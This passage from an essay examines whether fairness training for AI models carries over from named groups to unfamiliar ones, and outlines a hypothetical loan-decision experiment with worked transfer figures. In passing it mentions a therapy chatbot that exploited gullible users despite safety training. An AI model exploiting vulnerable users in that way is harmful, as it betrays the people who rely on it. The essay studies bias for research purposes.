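A second experiment, which bears more directly on transfer, used neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Cause", for example, often appears near "damage", and "restore" near "peace". The models connected these neutral words with pleasant and unpleasant ones too, but reasoning did not weaken the connection in any of the four model families. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings out values that developers emphasised in training, which would affect social stereotypes but not associations in general.

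The stereotypes show a similar pattern. Reasoning reduced the link between race and guilt most and barely affected the links for skin tone and body weight. Apsel and Jones note that words such as "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people. Both findings are consistent with the idea that reasoning corrects a bias when the model recognises a well-known prejudice. But no principle of fairness requires a model to treat the words "cause" and "restore" alike, so the experiment does not show what a model would do with an unfamiliar group of people.

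### An experiment on transfer

Two earlier results suggest that fairness learned for named groups does not extend far to unnamed ones. In the hiring game, appeals to fairness helped much less than a bonus for variety, and the therapy chatbot exploited gullible users even after extra safety training. But neither study compared a model trained to treat named groups fairly with an otherwise identical model that was not. The model without this training might have treated unnamed groups even worse, so we can't tell how much the training helped them.

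A direct test could use invented loan applicants whose chances of repaying depend only on income, debts and missed payments. Each application would also mention the applicant's sex, ethnicity, religion and ancestral village, and whether they own a dog. The villages would be fictional, so that no earlier training could have covered them. One further group would consist of everyone whose application exceeds a certain value on a weighted sum of forty small details of wording. Before using this last group, the researchers would have to check that people who try to describe it can't predict who belongs to it. They would then proceed as follows:

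1. Train a model on past decisions in which each of six groups, one for each attribute, has an approval rate 20 points lower than that of equally reliable applicants. Confirm that the model has learned all six gaps.
2. Make two copies. Train the first on pairs of applications that differ only in sex or ethnicity, and reward it for giving both the same decision. Train the second for equally long on an unrelated task, such as summarising letters.
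3. Measure all six gaps again in both copies, on new applicants.
4. For each group left out of the fairness training, divide the fall in its gap by the average fall for sex and ethnicity, after subtracting any change in the second copy.

Suppose the gaps for sex and ethnicity fall from 20 points to 2, a drop of 18, and the second copy does not change. If the gap for religion falls from 20 points to 8, a drop of 12, the transfer is 12/18, or 67%. If the gap for dog owners falls to 14, the transfer is 33%, and if the gap for the group without a description falls to 19, it is 6%. With 2,000 applicants inside each group and 2,000 outside it, chance would typically move a measured gap by up to 2 points, so the 6% would be indistinguishable from zero.

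The researchers would also have to check that missed payments still lower an applicant's chances, because a model that approved everyone would close all six gaps without learning anything about fairness. Repeating the experiment with different attributes in the fairness training would show whether any improvement on religion occurs because religion resembles ethnicity or because the model has learned a general rule. Even a clear result might not hold for biases a model picks up from ordinary data, since those may be harder to remove than biases that researchers plant.

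Results like those in the example would call for different fixes for different groups. To help dog owners, developers could add more kinds of people to the fairness training and test whether the transfer improves. More examples would probably do little for the group without a description, because the model may have no way to detect that the norm applies. Training for the worst-off share doesn't require the model to detect this, but it does require reliable data on outcomes, including for people the bank would normally refuse. The bank could get some of that data by lending to a small random sample of those people.
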